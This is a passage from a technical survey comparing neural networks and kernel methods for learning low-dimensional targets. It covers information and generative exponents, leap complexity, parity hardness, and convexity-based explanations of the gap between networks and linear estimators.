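Zhu and colleagues compare this with a proof for two-layer networks trained by a form of stochastic gradient descent. Their method needs fewer samples by a factor of √d when the leap complexity is 1, and more samples by the same factor when it is higher. In their simulations it beat the networks on a target of leap complexity 2. They reported the best test loss over a range of depths, widths and batch sizes, which favours the networks, but tried only two learning rates. When the inputs were 200 pixels from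 real photographs and the labels were still artificial, the methods performed similarly.

Part of the kernel's advantage comes from being given the target's coordinate axes. The term x_1 + x_2 reveals two coordinates but only one direction. When Zhu and colleagues rotated the target and used the full matrix G, the method needed more samples and about 40 rounds instead of 10. They conjecture, but do not prove, that their guarantees carry over to this case.

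The proof also depends on fresh data in every round, because errors could in principle build up if the data were reused. Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*, show that this buildup does not occur for multi-output predictors that are linear in x. When the number of relevant directions is fixed, the feature matrix stays within order √(d/n) of its infinite-data value in every round, even though all rounds use the same samples.

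### How much of the gap remains

Kernels still do not match networks under the theorem about a single fit. The degree-one part of a target is a linear function a·x, whose gradient is a at every input, so its AGOP shows only one direction. With two or more relevant directions, p must therefore be at least 2, and the theorem requires more than d² samples. The table compares the figures for a target of degree four whose quadratic part varies in all relevant directions, counting only powers of d.

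| Method | Samples | At d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed kernel, accurate prediction | d⁴ | 10^12 |
| Fixed kernel, finding the subspace from its gradients | just over d² | 10^6 |
| Reweighted kernel, if the relevant directions are coordinates | just over d^1.5 | 32,000 |
| Network, several gradient steps | about d | 1,000 |

The kernel results are for inputs made up of 1s and −1s, while the last row, from Zhang and colleagues, is for Gaussian inputs. Most of the original gap is gone. The second and last rows still differ by a factor of d, which is also the difference between taking one gradient step on a network and taking several.

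The gap at realistic sizes may be smaller. The network's figure rises to several hundred thousand when one direction is twice as strong as another. The d² is also only an upper bound on the number of samples needed, and the faint traces that help the reweighted kernel might help in the rotated case too. Repeated rounds can avoid the d² when the linear part of the target reveals one direction and the other terms reveal the rest one by one, as in z_1 + z_1z_2, though for rotated targets the evidence is experimental.

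### Optimising the projection directly

An alternative to the AGOP is to treat the projection as another unknown in the regression. Huang, Labarrière and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Index Models with Hyper-Kernel Ridge Regression*, minimise

(1/n) Σ_i (y_i − g(Bx_i))² + λ‖g‖²

over both a matrix B with r rows and d columns and a function g of r variables in the kernel's function space. For any given B, this is ordinary kernel ridge regression on r inputs.

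If the kernel has s derivatives and the target belongs to its function space under the right projection, the excess risk is at most a constant times

dr · n^(-s/(r+s)),

where the true exponent can be arbitrarily close to the one shown. For large n the factor dr shrinks, and the bound becomes roughly (dr/n)^(s/(r+s)). Since B has dr entries, the bound depends on the number of samples per unknown entry. With d = 100, r = 2 and s = 1, an error of 0.1 takes about 200,000 samples if one ignores constants. The corresponding figure for a target with a bounded slope and no further structure was 10^51. One need not know r in advance, because choosing it on held-out data preserves the rate. In experiments with 50 inputs and 3 relevant directions, a guess below 3 severely hurt accuracy, while a guess of 20 often did better than the true value.

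The constant may include further powers of d. The theorem assumes inputs of length at most 1, so if they vary equally in all directions, u·x is typically about 1/√d. A target that changes noticeably over that range must get steeper as d grows, which increases its norm in the kernel's function space, and such bounds depend on that norm.

A more serious problem is that the guarantee covers only the global minimum, which may be hard to compute because the objective is not convex in B. Huang and colleagues analyse two algorithms that alternate between improving B by gradient descent and improving the kernel coefficients. They prove only that, under a condition on the kernel matrix, these converge to a critical point, where the gradient is zero. One algorithm often got stuck in poor local minima, and they chose the best of ten random starting matrices to reduce the risk. Their method escapes the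 curse of dimensionality in the number of samples, but they do not prove that any fast algorithm finds the solution. The method also relies on gradient descent, so it is better evidence that feature learning doesn't need networks than that it doesn't need gradient training.

### Labels inside the kernel

Defenders of the network view can reply that these methods support their main point. In its first round, the RFM is ordinary kernel regression, which is a linear estimator. But the matrix G is computed from the slopes of that first predictor, so it depends on the labels. From the second round on, the kernel K_G depends on the labels too, and the predictor is no longer a linear estimator, so the convex-hull theorem that Suzuki and Akiyama rely on applies only to the first round. The bound of Ghorbani and colleagues also stops applying after that round, because K_G no longer treats all directions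 alike.

Li and Lin (2025), in *Supporting Evidence for the Adaptive Feature Program Across Diverse Models*, make the same distinction between a fixed feature map and one that gradient descent trains along with the coefficients. An RFM also changes its feature map, but it uses a formula instead of gradient descent.

The reply is correct and narrows the disagreement, since both sides now accept that a method must use the labels to choose its features. The linear RFM of Cheng and colleagues makes the distinction clear, because its predictor is linear in x but not in the labels. It converges to the solution of a convex problem, which is to minimise the squared error plus a smoothed penalty on the singular values of the coefficient matrix.

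Kernels chosen by cross-validation, which compares candidates on held-out labels, fall between the two categories. How much they can adapt depends on the candidates. If the candidates are all rotation-invariant kernels with different widths and penalties, cross-validation hardly helps, because the barriers proved by Ghorbani and colleagues and by Donhauser and colleagues apply to all of them.

Cross-validation can be a form of feature learning if it chooses from a different list of kernels. Suppose a target depends on 2 of 100 coordinates. One can fit a two-variable kernel to each of the 4,950 pairs and keep the best, which takes few extra samples. If the target instead depends on an arbitrary plane in the 100 dimensions, the list would need something like 10^100 kernels, far too many to fit. The RFM, hyper-kernel ridge regression and gradient descent on a network all avoid this search.

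### Features that one matrix cannot hold

The RFM uses the same matrix G everywhere, which is a handicap if different directions matter in different regions. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) studies inputs that fall into clusters, each with its own relevant direction. One example has 25 clusters and 60 coordinates. The first 25 coordinates identify the cluster, each of the next 25 determines the label in one cluster only, and the last 10 never matter. Averaging gradients over all the data gives weight to all 25 predictive coordinates but loses the information about which cluster each one belongs to.

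With one or two clusters, the RFM performed about as well as two-layer networks and much better than a fixed kernel. As the number of clusters grew, its lead over the fixed kernel shrank, while the networks stayed ahead of both. Many of the networks' neurons had specialised in a single cluster. With GELU activation, about 78% of the active neurons pointed almost entirely into the plane of one cluster's mean and relevant direction, compared with only 16% with ReLU. Abedsoltan and colleagues also prove, in a simplified setting, that a network can reach vanishing error with polynomially many samples in K, while methods with a single global low-dimensional representation need more than polynomially many.

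Kernels can use local matrices as well. Abedsoltan and colleagues trained a separate RFM on the true members of each cluster, and the networks approached the performance of these RFMs when given enough data. In *Local EGOP for Continuous Index Learning*, Kokot, Hemmady and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for cluster labels by recomputing G around each prediction point. They assume that the target varies only along a curved low-dimensional surface, while the inputs also spread out around it. Their bound on the squared error is of order n^(-2/(q+2)), where q describes how fast the volume of the kernel's neighbourhood shrinks. An unadapted kernel has q = d, which gives the classical rate for functions with bounded slope. With adaptation, the rate depends on the dimension of the surface and not on the number of noise directions around it. The analysis replaces parts of the algorithm with an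 idealised infinite-data version, and the method has to repeat its computation for every new input.

RFMs have a harder time imitating the features that deeper networks learn. In the target p(x)³, p is the sum of 50 squared Gaussian inputs minus the sum of 50 others, divided by √200. Flipping the sign of any input leaves p unchanged, so the off-diagonal entries of the AGOP average to zero, and by symmetry the diagonal entries are all equal. The AGOP is therefore a multiple of the identity, so it rescales every input equally, which doesn't help. The useful feature is p itself, a quadratic function of the inputs. A three-layer network can build it in its middle layer, but an RFM cannot express it as a rescaling of the inputs. Radhakrishnan and colleagues applied their method only to the inputs and left the features of deeper layers to future work.

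## The view that some low-dimensional functions stay hard for gradient training

Theorems about feature learning assume that the labels give an early signal about the relevant directions, such as an average Hessian of full rank. Some targets with a single relevant direction give only a weak signal. Gérard Ben Arous, Emmanuel Abbe, Joan Bruna and their co-authors have worked out how the number of samples needed for training depends on the strength of this signal. For unfavourable targets, that number grows like a high power of d, although an exhaustive search would find the direction with about d samples. A small relevant dimension therefore does not guarantee that gradient descent will find the relevant directions with a reasonable number of samples.

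### The information exponent

Take a single-index target g(z) with z = u·x, where u is an unknown direction of length one and the inputs are standard Gaussian, so that z is a standard normal variable. One can write the link function g as a sum of Hermite polynomials,

g(z) = c_0 + c_1 h_1(z) + c_2 h_2(z) + c_3 h_3(z) + …

Here h_1 is z, and h_2, h_3 and h_4 are z² − 1, z³ − 3z and z⁴ − 6z² + 3, each rescaled to have variance 1. The coefficient c_k is the average of g(z)h_k(z), and the information exponent is the smallest k ≥ 1 for which c_k is not zero. The link z³ − 3z has exponent 3, but z³ has exponent 1 because it contains a multiple of h_1. The ReLU and the sigmoid also have exponent 1, and z² has exponent 2.

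Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, showed that this number determines the cost of one-pass stochastic gradient descent, which uses each example for one step and then discards it. They train a single neuron g(w·x) that already has the right link function, and keep w at length one. Its expected squared error depends only on the overlap m = w·u and equals

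2 Σ_j c_j² (1 − m^j) + the noise variance.

A random w has an overlap m with u of about 1/√d. When m is this small, the term with the smallest exponent, k, dominates, so the error falls by an amount proportional to m^k and its slope is proportional to m^(k−1). With k = 3 and d = 10,000, the slope is about ten thousand times smaller than when w points roughly along u. Nearly all of the sphere lies in this flat region, so training almost always starts there.

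A short calculation gives the time needed to escape. Write the step size as δ/d. One step raises m by about (δ/d)·m^(k−1), so doubling the initial overlap takes about d^(k/2)/δ steps. Meanwhile, each example also pushes m up or down at random by about δ/d, and after T steps these pushes add up to about δ√T/d. They must stay below the initial overlap of 1/√d, which limits δ to √(d/T). Putting this value into the number of steps gives

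T ≈ d^(k−1).

When the information exponent k is at least 3, online SGD needs about d^(k−1) samples, which is d² for k = 3 and d³ for k = 4. It needs about d samples for k = 1 and d log d for k = 2, because at k = 2 the overlap with the target direction grows exponentially. Ben Arous and colleagues prove that these numbers are both sufficient and necessary, up to logarithmic factors.

Once the neuron has escaped, about d further samples are enough, whatever the exponent. Simulations in 3,000 dimensions used 300,000 samples for the link z² and 90 million for z³ − 3z, almost all of them for the escape. When the neuron started at an overlap of 0.5, training with 1.5 million samples quickly found the direction for both links.

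The calculation assumes that the neuron has the right link function. If it doesn't, the coefficients of the two functions multiply each other, and their signs can differ. For example, the error may behave like −m² + m⁴, which has its minimum at about m = 0.71. Training then finds a direction that overlaps with u but never fully aligns with it.

The exponent describes the limit of large d and can be misleading at moderate d. The link z³ − 2.9z has exponent 1 because its Hermite expansion, (z³ − 3z) + 0.1z, contains a linear term. At the initial overlap, the linear term contributes 0.01 to the slope and the cubic term contributes 18/d, up to a common factor. The cubic term is therefore stronger at the start when d is below 1,800.

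### Correlational queries

A better algorithm than one-pass training might escape sooner. To find out how much sooner, theorists study how a method can use the labels. With the squared loss, the labels enter the gradient only through averages of y·φ(x), where φ is some function of the input. In a correlational statistical query, the method requests one such average and receives an answer that may be off by up to a tolerance τ.

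For two random directions u and u′, the correlation between h_k(u·x) and h_k(u′·x) is (u·u′)^k, or about d^(−k/2), which is one in a million when d = 1,000 and k = 4. There are exponentially many of these nearly uncorrelated targets, and no single query φ can have a squared correlation much above d^(−k/2) with more than a few of them. A query with a tolerance τ above d^(−k/4) therefore rules out very few candidates. If τ is set to the sampling error 1/√n, a method that makes polynomially many correlational queries needs about d^(k/2) samples. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi proved the bound on queries in 2022, and a later method that smooths the loss matches it.

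Converting the tolerance τ into a sample size n is a heuristic step, because sampling errors are random while the theorem allows worst-case errors up to τ. The bound also assumes that the algorithm uses the labels only through correlations, and gradient descent violates this assumption when it reuses an example.

### Using the same examples twice

Suppose a neuron σ(w·x) starts at w = 0 and takes a gradient step on the example (x, y) with step size η. If one ignores the neuron's own small output, w becomes ησ′(0)·y·x. A second step on the same example adds a multiple of

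y · σ′(c·y) · x, where c = ησ′(0)‖x‖².

The squared length ‖x‖² is about d, so c is neither tiny nor huge when η is around 1/d. The second step thus multiplies the input by a nonlinear function of the label, even though the loss is still the squared loss. Expanding σ′ produces terms in y², y³ and higher powers. For y = z³ − 3z, the average of y·z is zero but the average of y³·z is 324, so the y³ term pushes w along u from the beginning.

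Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, prove that two steps on the same batch of order d examples can give the weights a substantial overlap with every relevant direction v for which some polynomial F makes the average of F(y)·(v·x) non-zero. They simulated a single ReLU neuron in 5,000 dimensions with batches of 15,000 examples. For the link function z³ − 3z, the neuron found the direction in two steps when it reused the batch, but learned nothing when each step used a fresh batch. For z⁴ − 6z² + 3, it failed with either kind of batch. That link function is even, so its direction is hard in Montanari and Wang's sense, and no fixed number of steps can find it.

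Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, prove that a two-layer network can reach a small prediction error, not just an overlap with the hidden direction, for every polynomial link, including even ones. This takes about d samples, up to logarithmic factors and a constant that grows exponentially with the degree of the link. Their algorithm uses each batch for two consecutive steps and trains the output weights only after the hidden weights have found the direction. Each neuron has its own polynomial activation with random coefficients, which is unusual, and the proof relies on the fraction of neurons whose coefficients happen to suit the target.

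Their experiment is closer to ordinary training. They trained 1,024 ReLU neurons on the link z³ − 3z. Gradient descent on one fixed dataset reached a low test error with a number of samples proportional to d, while one-pass training in batches of eight did not find the direction even with on the order of d² samples. These results refuted a conjecture of Abbe and co-authors that reusing data could reduce the number of samples needed only to d^(k/2).

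### The generative exponent

Reusing a batch helps because it transforms the labels, which raises the question of how much any label transformation can help. In *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024) define the generative exponent k* as the smallest k ≥ 1 for which the average of h_k(z) among examples with the same label y is nonzero for some labels y. They prove that k* is also the smallest information exponent achievable by replacing y with some function T(y), so it is never larger than the information exponent of the original labels.

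For z³ − 3z, a suitable T is 1 when the function exceeds 2 and 0 otherwise. The function exceeds 2 only when z exceeds 2, which happens for 2.3% of the examples. Among these, z averages 2.4, so their mean input points along u, apart from sampling error. With about eight samples per dimension, counting all examples, the component of that mean along u is as large as the sampling error. So k* is 1, although the information exponent is 3.

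The same argument shows that k* is at most 2 for every polynomial. Far from zero on each side, a polynomial only rises or only falls, so labels close to a very large value come from z in one short interval or in two short intervals on opposite sides of zero. If there is one interval, the average of z is far from zero and k* is 1. If there are two, the average of z can be zero for all large labels only if the polynomial is even. In that case, the average of z² is still far above its usual value of 1, so k* is 2.

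Other simple functions are harder. Damian and colleagues show that g(z) = z²·exp(−z²) has k* = 4. For example, labels above 0.2 come from |z| between 0.51 and 1.59, and z² averages exactly 1 over this band, as it does over all examples. The same is true for every threshold, so no transformation of the labels produces a signal in z². The odd terms cancel by symmetry, and the first signal appears in h_4. Damian and colleagues also construct, for every whole number, a smooth, bounded link with that value of k*.

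They prove two lower bounds of order d^(k*/2) samples for k* ≥ 2:

- One covers statistical query algorithms, which may ask for the average of any bounded function of x and y, with a limited tolerance. It holds for any polynomial number of queries, and relies on the same heuristic that equates tolerance with sample size.
- The other covers low-degree methods, which compute polynomials of degree up to about (log d)² in the entries of the dataset. With noticeably fewer than d^(k*/2) samples, no such polynomial can distinguish the data from a dataset whose labels are unrelated to the inputs. Extending this to every polynomial-time algorithm requires the low-degree conjecture, which nobody has proved.

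An algorithm that transforms the labels, builds a matrix from them and takes its leading eigenvector needs on the order of d^(k*/2) samples, so the bounds are tight. The table shows only powers of d and assumes Gaussian inputs. The kernel column gives the number of samples that a fixed rotation-invariant kernel needs to fit the target.

| Link g(z) | k | k* | One-pass training | Network with reused batches | Best low-degree method | Fixed kernel |
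|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z³ | 1 | 1 | d | d | d | d³ |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 | d² | d | d | d³ |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | 2 | d³ | d | d | d⁴ |
| z²·exp(−z²) | 4 | 4 | d³ | d³ | d² | more than d⁴ |

The figures for reused batches come from Lee and colleagues, who prove a sample complexity of d^(k*−1) when k* is above 2. In the last row, at d = 1,000, their network needs about 10^9 samples, compared with 10^6 for the best low-degree method and a few thousand for an exhaustive search. A fixed kernel needs 10^12 samples just to beat a constant prediction, so the network keeps an advantage even on this target, but the number of samples it needs now grows as a high power of d.

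Some algorithms are not subject to either bound. Damian and colleagues prove that statistical query algorithms need more queries or samples than any fixed power of d to learn a rapidly oscillating cosine of u·x, with a frequency of order d^(1/4). But if the labels contain no noise, lattice algorithms, which search for small whole-number solutions to linear equations, find u in polynomial time. For noisy labels, Min Jae Song, Ilias Zadik and Bruna proved in 2021 that, under a cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm succeeds on a problem of this type, however many samples it has.

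### Staircases and leaps

With several relevant directions, finding one can make the next easier to find. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, study inputs of 1s and −1s and targets that depend on a fixed number of coordinates. Any such target is a sum of products of coordinates. It has the merged-staircase property if one can order the products so that each introduces at most one new coordinate. The target

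x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3

has the property, and x_1x_2x_3 alone lacks it. Every linear method needs on the order of d³ samples for either one.

The staircase x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 is easier for a network to learn than the single product x_1x_2x_3 because its lower-order terms give larger gradients early in training. The update to a hidden weight w_i is proportional to the average of y·σ′(w·x)·x_i. For the single product, the update to w_1 is roughly proportional to w_2w_3, which is about 1/d at the start, and the same holds for w_2 and w_3 by symmetry. In the staircase, the term x_1 gives w_1 an update that does not shrink with d, starting from the first step. Once w_1 is large, the term x_1x_2 gives w_2 an update proportional to w_1, and then x_1x_2x_3 gives w_3 an update proportional to w_1w_2.

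Abbe and colleagues prove that wide two-layer networks trained in one pass can learn a target with order d samples only if it has the merged-staircase property. The property is also sufficient, except for a negligible set of target coefficients. The exceptions include some symmetric targets, whose symmetry the network cannot break.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, later extended the condition to the leap complexity, which also determines the resources that Zhu and colleagues' reweighted kernels need. Staircases have leap 1. On Gaussian inputs, products of Hermite polynomials replace the products of coordinates, and a new coordinate counts as many times as the degree of its polynomial. A single-index target with information exponent k therefore has leap k. They conjecture that one-pass training takes about d^(L−1) steps for a leap L of at least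 2, and about d steps for leap 1. They prove this for a class of targets on Gaussian inputs, with a two-layer network trained one layer at a time.

Adding a term to a target can thus let gradient training learn it in far fewer steps. The product x_1x_2x_3x_4 takes about d³ steps, while x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3x_4 takes about d, up to logarithmic factors. Abbe and colleagues trained 300 neurons in 100 dimensions on a sum of four products with 1, 5, 9 and 14 coordinates, each containing the previous one. The error fell in stages separated by long plateaus. The network fitted the first product after roughly d steps. The next two products each add four coordinates and took on the order of d³ steps, and the last adds five and took on the order of d⁴.

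Like the information exponent, the leap describes only methods that see each example once. *The Generative Leap* (2025) extends the generative exponent to several directions and proves that the new exponent is never larger than the leap of the original labels. According to Zhang and colleagues, the new exponent is at most 2 for almost all common multi-index models, so fast algorithms need only about d samples.

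All these results keep the number of relevant directions fixed. *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) instead studies sums of about d^γ single-index polynomials, each with its own direction. Although each polynomial has a generative exponent of at most 2, for any γ > 0 the polynomials can be chosen so that statistical query algorithms need an arbitrarily high power of d.

### Parity of k hidden bits

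Transforming the labels doesn't help when the label y takes only two values, because every function of y then has the form a + b·y. The standard example is a parity, the product of k unknown coordinates out of d, where each coordinate is 1 or −1 at random. With d = 1,000 and k = 4, there are about 4 × 10^10 possible sets of coordinates. Each example rules out about half of the wrong sets, so 45 examples almost certainly leave only the right one.

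The relevant coordinates are hard to find because a guess with three of four correct has zero correlation with the label, just like a guess with none correct. Statistical query algorithms therefore need on the order of d^k queries of constant accuracy, about as many as it would take to try every subset of k coordinates.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained fifteen kinds of network on parities of up to 4 bits out of 30. With a suitable learning rate, each kind reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. For parities of k bits out of d, the number of steps grew as a power of d with an exponent proportional to k, though the exponent increased on larger problems. The error typically stayed at chance level for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

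The evidence suggests that this pattern does not come from a random search that eventually succeeds by chance. In a million runs, none finished far ahead of the others, and the time depended mainly on the initial weights, not on the random examples. Barak and colleagues explain the plateau by a small difference between the gradients of relevant and irrelevant weights, which accumulates steadily while the error is still flat. They prove that training a two-layer network with a batch size that grows like d^O(k) succeeds in a number of steps that does not depend on d.

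*Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) proves that a version of gradient descent that uses only the sign of each gradient entry needs about d^(k−1) samples. A fixed kernel needs about d^k, so the network's advantage is only a factor of d.

Gaussian elimination is a fast algorithm that the query bound does not cover. With inputs and labels written as 0s and 1s, a parity is a sum modulo 2 over the hidden subset, so each example gives a linear equation. Gaussian elimination solves the system with slightly more than d examples and about d³ operations, which is 10^9 at d = 1,000. It fails if even a small fraction of the labels is wrong, and most theorists believe that every algorithm then needs a running time of d raised to a power that grows with k.

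### Small networks as targets

Parities and specially built links may seem contrived, but a small ReLU network can also hide its directions. Consider

f(x) = |x_1| + |x_2| − (|x_1 + x_2| + |x_1 − x_2|)/√2.

Each absolute value takes two ReLU neurons, so f has eight neurons and two relevant directions. Rotating the pair (x_1, x_2) by 45 degrees turns f into −f. No nonzero polynomial of degree below 4 changes sign under this rotation, so f is uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree below 4 and has leap 4. A function with 2k neurons at equally spaced angles and alternating signs, where k is even, has leap k but still only two relevant directions.

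Cancellations like this one underlie two lower bounds from 2020 for networks with one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs. Surbhi Goel and co-authors proved that no polynomial number of correlational queries is enough when the width may grow with d. Ilias Diakonikolas and co-authors proved a bound of d to a power proportional to the number of hidden neurons. Both bounds apply to gradient descent with the squared loss on fresh data, but not to methods that transform the labels. In the example, f grows in proportion to the length of (x_1, x_2), so examples with large values of f² have unusually large x_1² and x_2². Squaring the labels therefore makes it possible to find the plane with about d samples.

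Excluding such methods requires a bound for general statistical queries, which is difficult to prove for real-valued functions. *On the hardness of learning under symmetries* (2024) points out that the usual way around the difficulty is to find two-valued functions within the class. Sitan Chen, Aravind Gollakota, Adam Klivans and Raghu Meka did this in 2022 for ReLU networks with two hidden layers. Roughly, such a network can compute a two-valued function of the signs of its Gaussian inputs and use the second layer to output zero wherever an input is too close to zero for its sign to be reliable. They proved that every statistical query algorithm needs a superpolynomial number of queries or a superpolynomially small tolerance to learn these networks, even without label noise. They extended the result to all polynomial-time algorithms under a cryptographic assumption. The hard networks grow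 with d, so the theorem does not cover targets with a fixed number of relevant directions.

Far simpler targets become hard if the input distribution may also be unfavourable. *Learning Neural Networks with Sparse Activations* (2024) shows that networks with at most one active hidden neuron per input can compute parities of about √d bits, which are exponentially hard for statistical query algorithms. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) proves hardness even for juntas, which are functions of a few unknown coordinates out of d. The proof assumes that learning with errors (LWE) is hard, meaning that it is hard to tell slightly noisy linear equations in a secret vector from random ones. Much of modern cryptography relies on the hardness of LWE.

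If LWE with n unknowns takes more than 2^O(n^(2/3)) time, then no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all functions of about √(log d)·(log log d)² coordinates. Under a stronger assumption about LWE, the same is true for functions of slightly more than log log d coordinates. The result applies to networks of any architecture trained by any polynomial-time procedure, and it rules out even doing slightly better than chance.

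Unlike the results about Gaussian inputs, Vardi's theorem requires the learner to handle any input distribution and the number of relevant coordinates to grow with d. If that number is a fixed r, trying every subset of r coordinates takes about d^r steps, which is polynomial in d, so the only question is how large the exponent must be. With log d relevant coordinates, the same search takes d^O(log d) steps, and under the stronger assumption Vardi shows that no algorithm can lower that exponent by much more than a factor of (log log d)².

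## Whether non-convexity is the cause of the gap

Suzuki and Akiyama conclude that the non-convexity of the network model causes the gap between networks and linear estimators. They mean that the set of target functions is non-convex. "Non-convexity" can also describe the training loss or the way the weights determine the network's function, and a result about one of these three need not hold for the others. Suzuki and Akiyama's explanation is too narrow, because some convex sets of targets produce an even wider gap.

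### Targets, losses and weights

A set of functions is convex if it contains the average of any two of its members. The set of functions that networks of a fixed width can compute is not convex, and the convex-hull argument relies only on this non-convexity.

A training loss is convex if the loss halfway between any two settings of the weights never exceeds the average of the losses at those settings. Suppose a network with two neurons and equal output weights fits the data perfectly when its hidden weight vectors are u and v. Swapping the neurons gives another perfect fit. Halfway between the two settings, both neurons have the hidden weights (u + v)/2, and the network usually fits badly. When it does, the loss there is higher than at either perfect fit, so the loss is not convex.

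A neural network's loss is non-convex because the map from weights to functions is not linear. With one input, the neuron a·max(0, wx) computes max(0, x) at a = w = 1 and −max(0, −x) at a = w = −1. The average of the two functions is x/2, but the average of the weights is a = w = 0, which gives the zero function. The squared error is convex in the predictions, so the loss is convex for any model whose predictions are linear in its weights, as in kernel regression and lazy training.

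A network's output can be nonlinear in its parameters, and its loss non-convex in them, even though the functions it can compute form a convex set. This happens when the width is unlimited and only the total weight of the neurons is bounded.

### A convex class with a wider gap

Rahul Parhi and Robert Nowak study such a class in *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*. Their targets are functions on the unit ball in d dimensions of the form

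f(x) = Σ_k v_k max(0, w_k · x − b_k) + c · x + c₀, with Σ_k |v_k| ≤ C,

where each w_k has length one. The sum may have any number of terms, and the class includes the limits of such sums. It is a ball in the variation space. The average of two members has a total weight of at most C, so the class is convex. It is its own hull, and the convex-hull argument gives no gap at all.

Parhi and Nowak prove that the best possible excess risk over this class is of order n^(-(d+3)/(2d+3)), up to logarithmic factors, and that a ReLU network trained to the global minimum with weight decay achieves it. For linear estimators they prove a lower bound of order n^(-3/(d+3)).

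A rough calculation gives the rate for linear estimators. A linear estimator in effect fits the coefficients of D fixed functions, which can resolve details of width h = D^(-1/d). Each ReLU neuron has a crease along a hyperplane. Smoothing the crease at scale h causes an error of about h in a layer of thickness h, so the squared error adds about h²·h = h³ to the excess risk. Noise in the D estimated coefficients adds about D/n = h^(-d)/n. The two terms are equal at h = n^(-1/(d+3)), which gives a rate of n^(-3/(d+3)).

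A network can put its creases where the target has them. If K neurons are drawn at random in proportion to their weight in the target, their average has a squared error of about 1/K in any dimension, by an argument that goes back to Bernard Maurey and Gilles Pisier. A more careful choice of neurons improves this to K^(-(d+3)/d). Fitting K neurons to n noisy samples adds an error of about K/n, and the two errors balance at K = n^(d/(2d+3)), which gives the network's rate.

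The constants in both bounds depend on d, so the table shows how many times more data each method needs to halve its error, a ratio in which the constants cancel.

| Dimension d | Network exponent | Linear exponent | Data to halve the error, network | Data to halve the error, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 2.4 times | 2.5 times |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 3.4 times | 20 times |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 3.9 times | 2 × 10^10 times |

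The linear exponent falls to zero here, which is the curse of dimensionality in its exponential form. In Suzuki and Akiyama's lower bound for a non-convex class, the exponent never falls below 1/2.

However, the rates apply only to very large samples. With a million samples in 100 dimensions, the width h in the calculation is 0.87, nearly the radius of the ball, so a linear estimator cannot yet resolve the creases. At that sample size, the degree-by-degree barrier of Ghorbani and colleagues is a better guide to what kernels can learn.

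The class is the closed convex hull of targets that consist of one neuron with weight C or −C plus a linear function. By the convex-hull theorem, linear estimators therefore have the same worst-case error on these single-neuron targets as on the whole class, and the rate n^(-3/(d+3)) is a lower bound for both. Other methods can do better on the single-neuron targets, which have only about 2d unknown parameters. An excess risk of order d/n is possible in principle, compared with roughly n^(-1/2) for the whole class in high dimension. Non-convexity of the targets thus widens the gap, but most of the gap at large d exists without it.

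Some gap remains even with a single input, where the exponent is 4/5 for networks and 3/4 for kernel methods. Parhi and Nowak trace it to targets that vary rapidly in some regions and slowly in others. They fitted such a target with a cubic smoothing spline, which is a kernel method. With a strong penalty the spline flattened the rapid oscillations, and with a weak one it followed the noise where the target varied slowly. A ReLU network fitted both regions well. They chose the penalties by eye, so the experiment only illustrates the theorem. In two dimensions, a thin-plate spline (another kernel method) and a network both recovered a sum of three Gaussian bumps, but the spline did poorly on a triangular wave running in one direction. For one input, classical methods such as wavelet shrinkage also achieve the network's rate, so closing this gap does not require a network.

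### One spike among ten thousand numbers

A simpler estimation problem shows what linear methods lack. Suppose we observe 10,000 numbers

y_i = θ_i + noise,

where the noise has variance 1, and want to estimate all the θ_i with the smallest total squared error. The θ_i could be the coefficients of a target function in some expansion. Exactly one of them is not zero. It equals 10 or −10, and we don't know its position.

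The best linear method multiplies every observation by the same factor c. Its risk is

(1 − c)² · 100 + 10,000 c²,

which is smallest at c ≈ 0.0099, where it is 99. Always guessing zero has a risk of 100, so the linear method gains almost nothing. It has to apply the same factor everywhere because the weights cannot depend on which observation turned out to be large.

Thresholding does use that information. It keeps each observation whose size exceeds √(2 log 10,000), or about 4.3, and replaces the others with zero. The spike almost always exceeds the threshold and contributes 1 to the risk, from its own noise. An average of 0.18 empty positions also exceed the threshold by chance, and each adds about 20 to the risk, for an expected contribution of 3.6. The total risk is about 5.

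The set of possible spikes is not convex. Its hull is the ℓ1 ball of radius 10, which contains every vector whose entries have absolute values summing to at most 10. Some vectors in the ball have two or three entries of size 3 or 4, which are hard to tell from noise, so nonlinear methods do worse there. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting mean estimation over ℓ_p balls*, recall a result of David Donoho and Iain Johnstone that soft thresholding is optimal for such balls. This variant also moves the entries it keeps towards zero by the size of the threshold. Their formula gives a threshold of 3.7 for this example. The worst vectors spend the budget of 10 on spikes of about that size, and missing one costs 3.7², or 3.7 per unit of budget. That makes a risk of about 37. (The estimate applies to very many coordinates, and at this size the risk of soft thresholding is nearer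 30.)

The linear risk over the ℓ1 ball is still 99, because it depends on θ only through the sum of the squares θ_i². This sum is at most 100 in the ball, and a single spike reaches that maximum. So nonlinear methods beat linear ones by a factor of nearly three on a convex set, and the factor can be much larger. For a radius of 100 and 10^8 coordinates, the same formulas give a risk of about 10,000 for linear methods and 530 for thresholding.

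The right threshold depends on how sparse the vector is, which is usually unknown. *Adapting to Unknown Sparsity by controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Abramovich, Benjamini and colleagues, 2005) chooses the threshold from the data by limiting the expected share of kept entries that are really zero. This method is asymptotically minimax over a range of sparsity classes.

### Quadratic convexity

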